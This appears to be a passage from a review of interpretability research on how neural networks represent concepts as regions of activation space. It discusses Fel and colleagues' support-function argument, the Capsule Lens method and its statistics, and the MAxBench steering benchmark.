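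Fel and colleagues prove the general point with support functions. The support function of a region gives, for each direction u, the largest value of u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + … over all points x in the region. The support function of a sum of regions is the sum of their support functions. In the direction (1, 0), for example, the triangle reaches 4, the square reaches 2 and their sum, the pentagon, reaches 6. Recovering the parts from the pentagon alone requires splitting its support function, and there are infinitely many ways to do this.

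Their proof makes a small error in assuming that the difference between two support functions is always the support function of a region. A triangle, for example, can be split only into smaller copies of itself, never into line segments. The conclusion still holds, because a triangle with sides of length 4 is the sum of one with sides of length 3 and one with sides of length 1. So the activations do not determine how many domains there are, whereas the rotation argument showed only that distances do not determine the axes within a domain.

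As a remedy, Fel and colleagues suggest using the earlier layers and the attention weights, which record how the model put each token together. If one head contributed (0, 0) and another contributed (2, 0), the token (2, 0) is a brown rabbit, provided that the first head deals with animals and the second with colours. But a head may mix animals with colours, or several heads may share one domain, so the record of what each head contributed would still need interpretation. Fel and colleagues propose this as a direction for research and have not yet tried it.

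### Locating the region of a concept

Other researchers fit a simple shape to each concept without assuming how concepts combine. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) uses a shape it calls a capsule. The method takes the activations of 50 examples of a concept, scales each to length 1, and uses their average direction as the axis. A point is in the capsule if its angle from the axis is no larger than the largest angle among the examples, and its length is between those of the shortest and longest examples before scaling. For the activations (4, 3) and (6, 8), the axis is the diagonal, and the lengths run from 5 to 10.

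Across about 260,000 capsules from several vision and language models, an average of 94.3% of new examples fell inside their concept's capsule. This is little evidence about the shape of concepts, because we should expect about 94% for any collection of examples, even a random one. A new example exceeds the largest of 50 earlier values about one time in 51, and a capsule has three such limits.

Tang and colleagues also measured how well capsules exclude non-examples. They tested equal numbers of examples and non-examples, and calculated what share of the items inside the capsule were examples. The share was 0.50 to 0.55 for visual concepts, where 0.5 means no separation, and 0.79 for concepts defined by particular words. In the vision component of one model, a share of 0.504 implies that a typical capsule contained about 93% of the images that did not show the concept.

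Capsules are not convex either. The points (4, 3) and (3, 4) both belong to the capsule above, but the point halfway between them has a length of 4.95, just below the lower limit. In wide capsules this shortfall is much larger. A good fit would therefore not support Criterion P.

The method is more useful for following changes during training, because it reduces each region to a few numbers. Tang and colleagues trained the image model CLIP from scratch and found that the capsules in its last block became much narrower. When they trained a language model to solve mathematical problems, most capsules hardly changed, but the one for "minute" narrowed considerably in the last layer.

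None of this shows whether a model uses the regions. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly by drawing random points from a proposed region, mixing them into a model's activations, and checking what the model writes. If the model uses a region for animals, points from that region should make it write about many different animals. The paper compares ten methods on six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) in four language models.

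Flat regions centred on the average activation of a concept's examples worked better than regions that pass through the origin, and most of the advantage came from the centre, not from the choice of directions. This favours Gärdenfors's view that a concept has a location in the space over the view that it is only a direction. Fitted curves did about as well as the best other methods, but Appapogu and colleagues could apply them only to days and years, because the method needs values in a known order. No method was consistently better than prompting the model to write about the concept.
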